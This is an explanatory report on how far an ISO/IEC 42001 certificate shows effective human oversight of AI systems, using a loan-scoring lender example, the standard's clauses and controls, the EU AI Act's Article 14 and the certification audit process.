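# ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence of AI oversight in practice

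## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is and what it could be evidence of

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. The first edition, ISO/IEC (2023), came out on 18 December 2023. An organisation that thinks it meets the standard can bring in an outside auditor, and it gets a certificate if the auditor agrees. The certificate typically runs for three years, with a shorter audit each year (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

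Organisations show the certificate to customers and regulators, who often want to know whether people really oversee the organisation's AI systems and can correct or stop them. The certificate doesn't establish this directly, because it is about the organisation as a whole and not about what people do on an ordinary working day. Inferring day-to-day oversight from the certificate takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

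### What a management system is

A lender might use an AI system to score loan applications and recommend refusing some of them. A credit officer looks at each recommended refusal before the letter goes out and can overrule the system. This is a simple case of human oversight, in which assigned people monitor an AI system and can disregard, override, correct or stop it.

The management system is everything the lender sets up to support that review. It has a written policy that a person reviews refusals, a manager responsible for the reviews, training for the officers, a log of their decisions, a monthly check of the log and a procedure for fixing any problems found. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), a national edition identical to the international text, defines a management system as a set of interacting elements of an organisation that establish policies, objectives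 and the processes to achieve those objectives. An AI management system directs how the organisation develops, provides or uses AI.

So the standard applies to the lender, and only indirectly to the scoring model. Danish Standards, in *ISO/IEC 42001*, describes it as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The lender follows a loop known as Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which it plans the reviews, carries them out, checks how they went and acts on the result. Dhiman works through a credit-scoring case much like this one, in which the standard supplies the "organizational backbone", meaning policies on model development, data governance, human oversight and incident reporting.

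ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions with other management-system standards, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A lender that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will have internal audits and management reviews running, and can extend them to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so hardly any organisation can have gone through a full certification cycle. The older certificates rest on the same kind of system and have a longer record, which helps in judging the newer one.

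### Who writes, audits, accredits and relies

JTC 1/SC 42, a joint ISO/IEC committee, wrote the standard, with the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. According to its page on certification, ISO does not issue certificates or allow anyone to use its logo in connection with certification.

A certification body is a company that audits an organisation against the standard and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. A certification body can hold accreditation from more than one accreditation body. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certification body to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from all three of ANAB in North America, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands.

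Accreditation is voluntary, though, and ISO adds that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. Two lenders may therefore truthfully claim an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when an outside body has reviewed the work of only one of their auditors. The AI-specific rules for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), so any certificate from the first year and a half of ISO/IEC 42001 predates them.

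People outside the lender also rely on the certificate. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, says companies use management-system certificates in general to build confidence with business partners, choose suppliers and qualify for tenders. UKAS adds regulators to the audience for the AI certificate. All these readers want to know something about the lender's practice without inspecting it themselves. The loan applicants, whom the officer's review is supposed to protect, are even further removed from that practice.

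### Four claims that are easily confused

Someone who points to the lender's certificate might have any of these in mind:

- A policy on oversight exists. The lender has a document under which a credit officer reviews every recommended refusal.
- People follow the policy. Officers do open the files and make a decision on each one.
- The oversight catches errors. When the system wrongly recommends a refusal, the officer notices and reverses it often enough.
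- The AI system is safe. Its use does no unacceptable harm to applicants, to the lender or to anyone else.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A lender can write a policy and forget it. Officers can follow the policy exactly and catch no errors if, for instance, they have forty seconds per file and no information beyond the score they are meant to check. Officers who are very good at spotting wrongful refusals can't help an applicant whom the system wrongly approves for a loan she cannot repay, because they never see her file. A later claim can also be true while an earlier one is false, since a very accurate scoring system might do little harm even without a reviewer.

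Oversight is effective if, in operation, the officers detect and correct enough of the errors they are there to catch. Oversight can take place without meeting this standard. What counts as enough depends on the stakes, and somebody has to decide it before anyone can judge whether the oversight is effective.

People in the certification business conflate these claims. When UKAS announced its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, it described the standard as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned" with recognised principles. That is the safety claim, or close to it. Elsewhere UKAS more carefully says the certificate shows that a competent and impartial body assessed the organisation's AI management system.

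According to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certification bodies, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented (ISO/IEC, 2015).

On its face, a certificate is evidence that an organisation has the policies its management system needs and that people carry them out. Whether it is also evidence that they catch errors depends on what "effectively" means. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation realises its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so the measure is the organisation's own plan. If the lender's objective is that an officer reviews every recommended refusal within two working days, and officers do so, the arrangement is effective in the standard's sense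 even if they have never reversed a mistake. If the objective were instead to reverse at least 80% of the wrongful refusals in a monthly test sample, an audit against it would give direct evidence of whether oversight works. Two lenders with the same certificate could differ in this way, and certification alone would not show which kind of objective each had set.

The certificate does not cover the safety of the AI system. As Dhiman points out, certification shows that an organisation operates a conforming management system, but does not by itself establish that a given high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The same limit applies to the older standards. In a joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (then the global association of accreditation bodies) warned that ISO 9001 sets requirements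 for a quality management system, not for products.

The same statement also supports a more generous reading. IAF and ISO wrote that customers of a certified organisation should expect it to consistently provide products that meet their requirements, which is a claim about results, although they added that it doesn't guarantee 100% conformity. ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification* describes the hope of giving the statement to every auditor, so that auditors would increasingly check whether certified systems achieve what customers expect of them. IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019) records that a broader document covering all management-system standards has since replaced the statement. But Accredia's summary of the broader document mostly lists activities. A certified organisation should have a suitable policy, provide resources, monitor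 its processes, run an effective internal audit, and manage the processes needed to reach the outcomes its standard intends. A lender could do all of this without knowing what share of wrongful refusals its officers catch.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A certificate can still be evidence of something it does not attest. Perhaps lenders that keep good logs and train their officers also tend to have officers who catch errors. If so, learning that a lender holds a certificate should raise one's confidence in its oversight, and it is useful to ask by how much.

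The standard way to measure this is the likelihood ratio. It is the chance that an organisation holds a certificate if its oversight is effective, divided by the chance that it holds one if its oversight is not effective:

likelihood ratio = P(certificate | effective oversight) ÷ P(certificate | ineffective oversight)

Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before hearing about the certificate) by this ratio gives the new odds. As an example with invented figures, suppose that half of 100 lenders have effective oversight, so the prior probability is 50%. Suppose also that 90% of the lenders with effective oversight hold a certificate, as do 60% of the others.

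| Illustrative numbers | Certificate | No certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ineffective oversight | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The table gives the same answer, since 45 of the 75 lenders with a certificate have effective oversight. The certificate therefore raises a well-informed buyer's estimate from 50% to 60%, but a buyer who treated it as proof would be wrong about two in every five certified lenders.

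If both rates were 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the buyer would stay at 50%. The same would hold if both rates were 10%, so a certificate isn't informative just because few organisations obtain it. It is evidence of effective oversight only if organisations with effective oversight obtain it more often than organisations without. If the rates were 90% and 10% respectively, the ratio would be 9 and the buyer could go from 50% to 90%.

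The starting point also matters. With a ratio of 1.5, a buyer who began at 20% ends up at about 27% and still thinks the lender's oversight probably doesn't work.

The 60% figure for the other lenders depends on both how many apply for certification and how many applicants pass, so it is not the rate at which auditors pass lenders with poor oversight. If every applicant passes, the ratio can still be 1.5, provided that 90% of the lenders with effective oversight apply and only 60% of the others do. In that case the audit does not distinguish between the two groups, and all the information comes from which lenders applied. This evidence weakens once large customers start to demand the certificate, because lenders with poor oversight then have as much reason to apply as anyone else, and the two rates converge.

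A missing certificate is also evidence, but its strength depends on how common certificates are. In the table, only 5 of the 25 lenders without one (20%) have effective oversight. Suppose instead that just 3% of lenders with effective oversight and 2% of those without it held a certificate. The ratio for holding one would still be 1.5, but lacking one would lower the buyer's estimate of the chance of effective oversight only from 50% to about 49.7%.

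### From the certificate to effective oversight

Measuring the two rates directly would require testing oversight at both certified and uncertified organisations. Without such tests, one has to examine the mechanism that is supposed to connect the certificate with the practice. The audit itself gives a buyer reason to believe that the lender's officers catch errors only if six premises hold.

1. The standard requires human oversight. If it leaves the matter to the organisation, a lender might earn the certificate without any reviewer.
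2. The audit checks the oversight. An auditor who reads the policy and never looks at what officers do with the files has checked only that a policy exists.
3. The auditor is reliable, meaning competent enough to recognise a failing review and independent enough to withhold the certificate over it.
4. The scope covers the system in question. The scope is the set of activities, AI systems, roles and sites to which the management system and its certificate apply, and the organisation draws that boundary itself. A certificate for the lender's customer-service chatbot is no guide to its credit decisions.
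5. Practice continues between audits. Officers may review with care in the week the auditor visits and wave files through in the busy season.
6. The practice works. Even diligent officers following a sensible procedure may be unable to tell a wrongful refusal from a justified one.

The last of these is the hardest to infer from conformity alone. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition acknowledges this where it defines a control as a measure that maintains or changes a risk, adding in a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

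When a premise fails, the certificate becomes weak evidence about the lender's oversight and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1, but this doesn't mean the oversight is bad. Scope can have this effect, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half the lenders of each kind seek a certificate that leaves out credit scoring, and 75% of them get it whether or not their credit review works. The other half get certificates at the earlier rates of 90% if their review works and 60% if it doesn't. Across all lenders, the rates are now 82.5% and 67.5%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" raises her probability that the review works from 50% to 55%. If she also reads the scope, she raises it to 60% when credit scoring is included and stays at 50% when it isn't.

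The premises also differ in how much work it takes to check them. Anyone with a copy of the standard can look up what it requires on oversight. Checking whether the officers catch errors requires giving them cases where the right answer is already known.

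## What the standard requires on human oversight

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls, carry them out and check that they work, but it does not require people to oversee those systems. Human oversight is one of many controls the organisation might choose. The guidance in Annex B recommends in several places that organisations consider human oversight, but an organisation can consider that guidance, decide against it and still conform.

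Some clauses can be read more strictly, so that a lender with serious risks could hardly conform without working oversight. How far that reading holds depends mostly on what the lender has written about its aims.

The European edition, published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026), adopts the 2023 text, so the clauses in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition are still current. In these clauses, as in other ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, so ignoring a "should" is not in itself a nonconformity.

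### How a lender arrives at its controls

A lender whose AI system recommends refusing some loan applications has to set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks before it assesses any particular risk (clause 6.1.1). The standard doesn't set a threshold. Dhiman notes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the lender to identify its AI risks and assess the possible consequences of each for itself, for individuals and for societies. The lender estimates how likely each risk is where it can, assigns it a level, compares that level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. One risk will be that the system wrongly recommends refusing creditworthy applicants. The lender must consider the harm to those applicants as well as its own lost business. The process must also be able to produce "consistent,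 valid and comparable results" when repeated.

Clause 6.1.4 requires an AI system impact assessment, in which the lender determines what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. The lender documents the result and considers it in the risk assessment. The foreseeable misuses a careful assessor lists might well include an officer accepting every recommendation without reading the file. The lender decides who else sees the result, so the standard gives a refused applicant no right to read it.

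Oversight could come in at the next step, risk treatment (clause 6.1.3). The lender:

1. selects a treatment option, such as reducing the risk or avoiding it;
2. determines every control it needs to carry out that option;
3. compares its controls with the list in Annex A, to verify that it has left out none that it needs;
4. adds controls of its own if those in Annex A are not enough;
5. considers the guidance in Annex B on how to implement the controls;
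6. writes a statement of applicability and a treatment plan;
7. gets the designated managers to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

When the lender determines its controls, it has several options that can conform to the standard. It might have a credit officer review every recommended refusal, retest the scoring model every quarter, or let refused applicants ask for a second decision. Its managers might instead accept the risk as it stands, if the lender's criteria allow that.

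### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Table A.1 in Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, which run from policies and roles to data, use and suppliers. None of them contains the words "human oversight", and none requires a person to review, override or stop an AI system. These come closest:

- A.3.2: define and allocate roles and responsibilities for AI "according to the needs of the organization".
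- A.4.6: document the people who develop, operate and maintain the AI system, and their competences.
- A.6.2.6: define and document what the system's ongoing operation needs, such as performance monitoring and repairs.
- A.9.2: define and document processes for the responsible use of AI systems.
- A.9.3: identify and document objectives to guide responsible use.
- A.9.4: ensure that people use the AI system according to its intended uses and its accompanying documentation.

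A lender could fulfil most of these with a document, but A.9.4 concerns what people do with the system. It can also bring in an oversight requirement from outside the standard. If the supplier's manual for the scoring system states that a trained officer must review each refusal, a lender that has adopted A.9.4 has to make sure this happens.

The main clauses are no more specific about human oversight. Their closest reference is a note to clause 4.1, which includes "AI governance and oversight professionals" in a long list of roles an organisation might have.

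An organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls, and it can design its own. It records its choices in the statement of applicability, which contains the controls it needs and a reason for including or excluding each one. It can exclude a control because its risk assessment doesn't find the control necessary, or because no external requirement calls for it. It can also exclude a control for some AI systems and keep it for others. An extract from the lender's statement might look like this (the entries are invented):

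| Control | Included? | Lender's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities | Yes | Credit officers and their manager need defined duties |
| A.6.1.3 Processes for responsible design and development | No | The lender buys its scoring system and develops none |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Yes | The lender uses AI in decisions about individuals |
| Lender's own control: an officer reviews every recommended refusal | Yes | Reduces the risk of wrongful refusals |

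Only the last row commits the lender to human review, and the lender added that row itself. Another lender could omit that row and still have a complete statement of applicability. A buyer who wants to know whether a certified lender has committed itself to oversight should therefore ask to see its controls. The lender must make them available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion to refuse.

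### Human oversight in the guidance

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each of the 38 controls. Human oversight comes up under seven of them.

| Guidance | Subject of the control | What the guidance covers |
|---|---|---|
| B.3.2 | Roles and responsibilities | Human oversight is an example of an area that can need defined roles |
| B.4.6 | Human resources | The necessary staff can include people in oversight roles |
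| B.5.3 | Records of impact assessments | The organisation should consider documenting oversight capabilities, processes and tools |
| B.6.1.3 | Design and development | Developers should consider oversight requirements, especially when the system can affect people |
| B.8.2 | Information for users | This can include how and when to override the system, and the need for oversight |
| B.9.3 | Objectives for responsible use | The organisation should determine at which stages to incorporate "meaningful human oversight objectives" |
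| B.9.4 | Intended use | Deployment can take specific resources, including those for any oversight the system needs |

B.9.3 gives the most detail. Its examples include human reviewers who check the AI system's outputs and have the authority to override its decisions. Other examples are providing oversight where the system's instructions call for it, monitoring the accuracy of the outputs, reporting concerns, and considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. The people who carry out the oversight should be trained and should understand the system's documentation and their own duties.

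A lender that did all this would have credible oversight. But the standard lists reviewers with authority to override only among the things that oversight objectives "can include", and "can" is the weakest of the three verbs. The standard also doesn't define human oversight, so a lender has to decide for itself what would make it "meaningful".

The most relevant guidance on stopping a system is B.6.2.7, which covers technical documentation. The organisation should document technical information on responsible operation, which can include a plan for managing failures. The plan might describe how to return the system to an earlier state or turn off certain features. The documentation can also cover functions that let users or operators influence how the system runs. A lender that follows this guidance would have a plan for failures on file, but B.6.2.7 does not require that an officer who sees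 the system going wrong be able to halt it.

Under B.1, organisations don't have to document or justify in the statement of applicability which guidance they follow. They can also modify the guidance or implement a control in their own way. A lender that excludes A.9.3 has to give a reason, but one that includes it can ignore everything in B.9.3 about reviewers without mentioning this in its statement. Someone who reads that statement will see A.9.3 marked as included and may well assume that the lender has reviewers.

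A table from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places oversight in much the same parts of the standard. It matches the outcomes in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Outcomes about prioritising and treating risks correspond to the main clauses. Two outcomes match only guidance in Annex B: that an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight, and that it has mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. An outcome on policies and roles for oversight has one match in the main clauses, the general requirement on competence in clause 7.2.

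### The case for a stricter reading

Annex B is normative, so it is a binding part of the standard, unlike Annexes C and D, which are informative. Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider the guidance in Annex B when it implements its controls. A lender that adopts A.9.3 without considering B.9.3 therefore breaches the standard. B.1 excuses the lender from recording its choices about the guidance in the statement of applicability, but clause 6.1.3 still requires it to retain documented information about the risk treatment process. An auditor could check those records for signs that the lender considered reviewers and overrides.

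The duty to consider human oversight is real but light, since a lender could do the thinking in an afternoon and decide against human review. The duty also depends on which controls are relevant. A lender that buys its scoring system and excludes A.6.1.3, on design and development, has little reason to consider the oversight guidance that accompanies that control.

The clauses on operation and evaluation give the stricter reading more support. Suppose a lender has chosen review by an officer as its treatment for wrongful refusals. Clause 8.1 requires it to carry out the reviews, keep enough records to be confident that they happened as planned, monitor whether they are effective, and consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. Clause 8.2 requires it to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, such as the supplier replacing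 the scoring model. Clause 8.3 requires it to verify that its treatment plan is effective and revise any treatment that isn't.

The lender must determine what it needs to measure and use methods that ensure valid results (clause 9.1). Internal auditors check the management system against the standard and the lender's own requirements (clause 9.2). Top management reviews trends in nonconformities, measurements and audit results (clause 9.3).

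The argument seems right for this lender. The lender has officers review refusals because some refusals are wrong, so a count of completed reviews wouldn't verify that the treatment works. It needs at least some idea of how many wrongful refusals its officers catch, but the standard doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a way to measure it. The argument also doesn't apply to a lender that never adopted human review for this purpose, since clause 8.1 covers only the controls an organisation has chosen.

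Competence also depends on the intended result. Under clause 7.2, the lender must determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and ensure that they have it. The standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills "to achieve intended results". If officers are meant to catch wrongful refusals, one who can't recognise them is not competent, however long she has worked in lending. Almost anyone would meet the requirement if officers were only meant to sign every file.

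Legal duties could also make human oversight part of what the standard requires. The standard defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, implied by custom, or obligatory. The lender's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, its AI objectives must take them into account, and clause 8.1 covers the processes it needs to meet requirements. So if the law obliges a lender to have reviewers who can override the system and it has none, it has a gap in its management system as well as a legal problem.

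Clause 4.2 has the organisation determine which requirements of its interested parties it will address through the AI management system. A lender might use this clause to leave out a regulator's requirement, but that would be hard to reconcile with a policy that commits the lender to meeting applicable requirements. The more important limit is that laws differ between countries, so the same review practice could conform to the standard in one country but not in another.

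### Two lenders with the same AI system

Suppose that Lender A and Lender B buy the same credit-scoring system, which has a function for overriding its recommendations.

Lender A teaches its credit officers what the score leaves out. They see the whole application and can reverse any recommended refusal. Lender A adopted the review to reduce wrongful refusals, and it regularly checks how many of these the officers catch.

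Lender B's policy requires a credit officer to sign off every refusal. The officer sees the applicant's name, the score and a box to tick. Lender B has switched off the override function, and its training covers only how to complete the form. Its risk assessment takes account of the harm to applicants and rates wrongful refusals as a moderate risk, which its managers have accepted. The lender describes the sign-off as a way to make a named person accountable for each refusal. Its objective is to have every refusal signed within two working days, and its monthly figures show that it always meets this.

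Assume for now that neither the law nor the supplier's manual requires human review. Does Lender B breach anything?

| Clause or control | What Lender B can show | Does it breach the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 Risk assessment | It assessed wrongful refusals, including the harm to applicants | No, unless the assessment is not a valid one |
| 6.1.3 Risk treatment | A statement of applicability, a plan, and managers' acceptance of the remaining risk | No, if its criteria allow that much risk |
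| 6.1.4 Impact assessment | A documented assessment that it considered in the risk assessment | No |
| 7.2 Competence | Training records for the sign-off task | No, because the intended result is a signature |
| 8.1 and 8.3 Operation | Monthly figures on signatures | No, because it planned nothing more |
| 9.1 to 9.3 Evaluation | Measurements, internal audits and management reviews | No |
| A.9.4 Intended use | A manual that doesn't call for human review | No |

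On these facts, Lender B conforms. An auditor might challenge its risk assessment, because rating wrongful refusals as only a moderate risk is convenient for the lender. But Lender B sets its own risk criteria, and the auditor would need to show that the assessment is invalid, not just lenient.

Small changes to the paperwork would alter the result. If Lender B had listed the sign-off as its treatment for wrongful refusals, clause 8.3 would require it to verify that the treatment is effective. It could not, because a sign-off that can't change a decision can't prevent a wrongful refusal. Lender B could correct this nonconformity by switching the override back on and training its officers. It could also redescribe the sign-off as an accountability measure and have its managers accept the risk, which would be much cheaper but would leave applicants no better off.

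Lender B would also be in breach if it had promised in its policy that officers can reverse a refusal, because its practice would not match its own plan. It would likewise be in breach if it had adopted A.9.4 and the supplier's manual called for a reviewer who can override the system.

Lender A has given an auditor far more to find fault with. If its officers skip reviews during a busy December, it has failed to carry out one of its own controls, while Lender B has no reviews to skip. Nothing in the standard stops either lender from getting the certificate, and Lender B may well get it more easily.

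### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, is much more specific. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reproduces the article in an appendix.

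Article 14(4) lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One requirement is to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The table pairs each ability with the closest text in ISO/IEC 42001.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Force of that text |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | B.8.2: information for users on accuracy, performance and limitations | Possibility |
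| Remain aware of automation bias | C.3.7: "technology complacency" as a source of risk | Informative only |
| Interpret the output correctly | B.6.2.4: ways to evaluate whether decision-makers can interpret the outputs | Example within a recommendation |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | B.9.3: reviewers with authority to override; B.8.2: information on how and when to override | Possibility |
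| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | B.6.2.7: a failure plan that might cover rollback or turning off features | Possibility |

ISO/IEC 42001 touches on each of the five oversight abilities listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but requires none of them. The gap is widest for the stop function. Article 14 describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The closest text in the standard concerns turning off some features, which is not the same as halting the system, and rollback plans, which may take days to carry out.

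The Act treats the two lenders differently. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on legal penalties and AI oversight, points out that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. It finds the same idea in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Under that draft, a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person placed between it and the decision can't in fact overturn its output, as is true of Lender B's officer.

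Since the scoring system has an override function, its supplier may have met this part of Article 14. Lender B's problem would be under Article 26, which requires deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. If that duty applies to Lender B, it has not been met, because the officers lack sufficient authority and probably training. The management system then fails to meet an applicable requirement, so an arrangement that previously conformed could become nonconforming because of the law, even if the officers' work stayed the same.

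*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them, shows a similar difference. For Article 14, it includes two checks from work by Sheridan and colleagues, one that an operator can take control of the system at any time during operation and another that operators can supervise it and intervene when necessary. It also uses control A.3.2 from ISO/IEC 42001, on roles and responsibilities, for which the check is that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight mechanisms. Lender B would pass this documentation check but fail the other two.

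Article 14 doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. It concerns what people are able to do, so an officer could have all five abilities and still miss most wrongful refusals. But unlike ISO/IEC 42001 on its own, it rules out an arrangement in which nobody can change the outcome.

### Separate standards for human oversight

ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, since August 2023. A draft went out to their members for a vote on 24 November 2025, according to the entry for ISO/IEC (2025) in the Serbian standards catalogue. On the same day, BSI released the draft for comment in Britain as *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025). DIN, the German standards institute, set a deadline of 16 February 2026 for comments in *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025). DIN's project page lists the November 2025 draft and no finished standard.

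The draft uses "human oversight" to mean human control and monitoring of AI systems. It extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. According to ISO/IEC (2024), that specification covers how to observe a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify that the arrangement works. ISO/IEC 42001 does not go into these practical questions, which someone would have to answer before relying on a person to take over from an AI system.

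Finishing ISO/IEC 42105 would not by itself change what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means, because the new document offers guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't refer to it. A lender could still use it, since a note to clause 6.1.3 allows organisations to take controls from existing sources. Lender B could ignore the document's recommendations, but if Lender A put them into its statement of applicability, it would have to implement them and monitor their effectiveness like any other control.

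A European draft, prEN 18229-3, goes further because it contains requirements for human oversight as well as guidance. It is Part 3 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. BSI opened it for comment in Britain on 30 July 2026 (*BS EN 18229-3*, 2026), and DIN (2026) issued a German draft edition dated September. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations developing it, intend it mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would therefore apply more directly to the supplier of the scoring system than to a lender that bought the system and switched off the override.

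## How the certification audit collects evidence

A certification auditor reads a lender's documents, samples its records, interviews its staff and watches some of them work. This is a reasonable way to find out whether credit officers carry out the reviews the lender has promised, provided that the auditor chooses the records and lapses are fairly common. It is much weaker evidence that the reviews catch wrongful refusals, because the auditor has to check this only if the lender has made catching them one of its own aims.

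ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for these audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, includes most of the clauses of both standards.

### Application and stage 1

Suppose Lender A, whose officers see the whole loan application and can reverse any recommended refusal, applies for certification. It tells the certification body what scope it wants, which sites and outsourced processes are involved, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body checks that it is competent to do the audit, works out how long the audit will take, and accepts or declines the application.

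Stage 1 covers design and readiness. The auditor collects the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and works out how the management system is supposed to run. At Lender A, she would also read the procedure for reviewing refusals. Sigman (2025), an auditor at the certification firm Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that stage 1 takes one or two days. LRQA tells clients in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* to expect a visit of about two days, following a plan that the auditor agrees with them beforehand.

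After stage 1, the auditor tells the lender about any concerns that could become nonconformities at stage 2, and the certification body allows time to resolve them when it schedules stage 2. It also tells the lender what other types of records the auditor may want to examine. This advance notice makes sense if the aim is to get lenders to improve, but it also shows them which problems and records to tidy up before the auditor checks them.

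### Stage 2

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor uses Stage 2 to evaluate whether the lender's management system is working in practice and to confirm that the lender follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. The auditor must also determine whether the lender has achieved the objectives it set for the system, and ensure that it has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists interviews, observation, and review of documents and records as ways to obtain information, and auditors can use others. At Lender A they might work like this:

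| Source of evidence | What the auditor might do | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the review procedure | What officers should do, and who is responsible |
| Records | Pick refusal letters and look for the matching reviews | Whether an officer recorded a review before each letter went out |
| Interviews | Ask an officer what she does when she disagrees with the score | Whether the officer knows that she can overrule it, and how |
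| Observation | Sit beside an officer as she works through a file | Whether the override functions, and what the officer reads when someone is watching |

The sources are more useful together. The log might show one officer completing 300 reviews in an eight-hour day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each. If she says in an interview that she reads every application in full, the auditor has good reason to doubt her.

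A lender can say in advance that some records are too sensitive to show. The certification body then has to decide whether it can audit adequately without them. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the lender arranges access.

A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", but the auditor does assess whether the management system can ensure that the lender meets its legal requirements. She would therefore ask how the lender makes sure its reviewers have the authority that Article 26 of the AI Act requires, but would not give a legal ruling on whether they have it.

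### Nonconformities and the decision

Suppose the auditor finds that Lender A's officers skipped some reviews in a busy December. She has to record this as a nonconformity against a specific requirement (here clause 8.1, on carrying out the chosen controls) and set out the evidence. She may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement" instead, or suggest a cause or a remedy.

The auditor also grades the nonconformity. ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one as one that doesn't. Three missed reviews that the manager had already spotted would probably be minor. If reviews had stopped for a month and nobody had noticed, the auditor could easily justify a major grade, because there would be serious doubt that the lender controls the process at all. Several minor nonconformities on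 the same issue can also amount to a major one.

The grade determines what has to happen before the lender gets its certificate. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that the lender has corrected the problem and dealt with its cause. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the lender's plan to fix the problem. Lender A could therefore receive its certificate while some officers are still skipping reviews, if it has an acceptable plan to stop them.

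An auditor who finds a lapse does not have to refuse the lender a certificate, and in many cases the lender will fix the problem and pass. The audit may therefore improve oversight at the lenders that go through it, but the certificate may not distinguish good lenders from bad ones very sharply.

Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the certification decision, based on the audit report, the comments on nonconformities and the audit team's recommendation. This person can see that the evidence in the report deserves a harsher grade, but cannot detect a problem in files the auditor never opened.

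### Surveillance, renewal and suspension

If Lender A's certification decision comes in March 2027, its first surveillance audit is due by March 2028 and its second in 2029. The recertification audit has to be complete before the certificate expires in March 2030.

A surveillance audit can cover only part of the management system, but it always includes the lender's internal audits and management review, earlier nonconformities, complaints, progress towards its objectives, and whether the lender still controls its operations. Sigman describes it as an abbreviated review that concentrates on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. The certification body can keep the certificate in force based on the audit team leader's conclusion alone, unless there is a major nonconformity or another reason to consider suspension.

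ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to review complaints and appeals it has received. A refused applicant could complain to the body that certified the lender, and that body would then have to consider whether the lender's management system is effective. This is one of the few ways affected people can contribute information to the process, although an applicant would first need to know that the certificate exists and who issued it.

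Recertification covers all the requirements again, along with the lender's record over the previous three years. Before the old certificate expires, the lender must correct any major nonconformity and the certification body must verify the correction. Otherwise the certificate lapses, though the certification body can restore it within six months if the outstanding work is finished.

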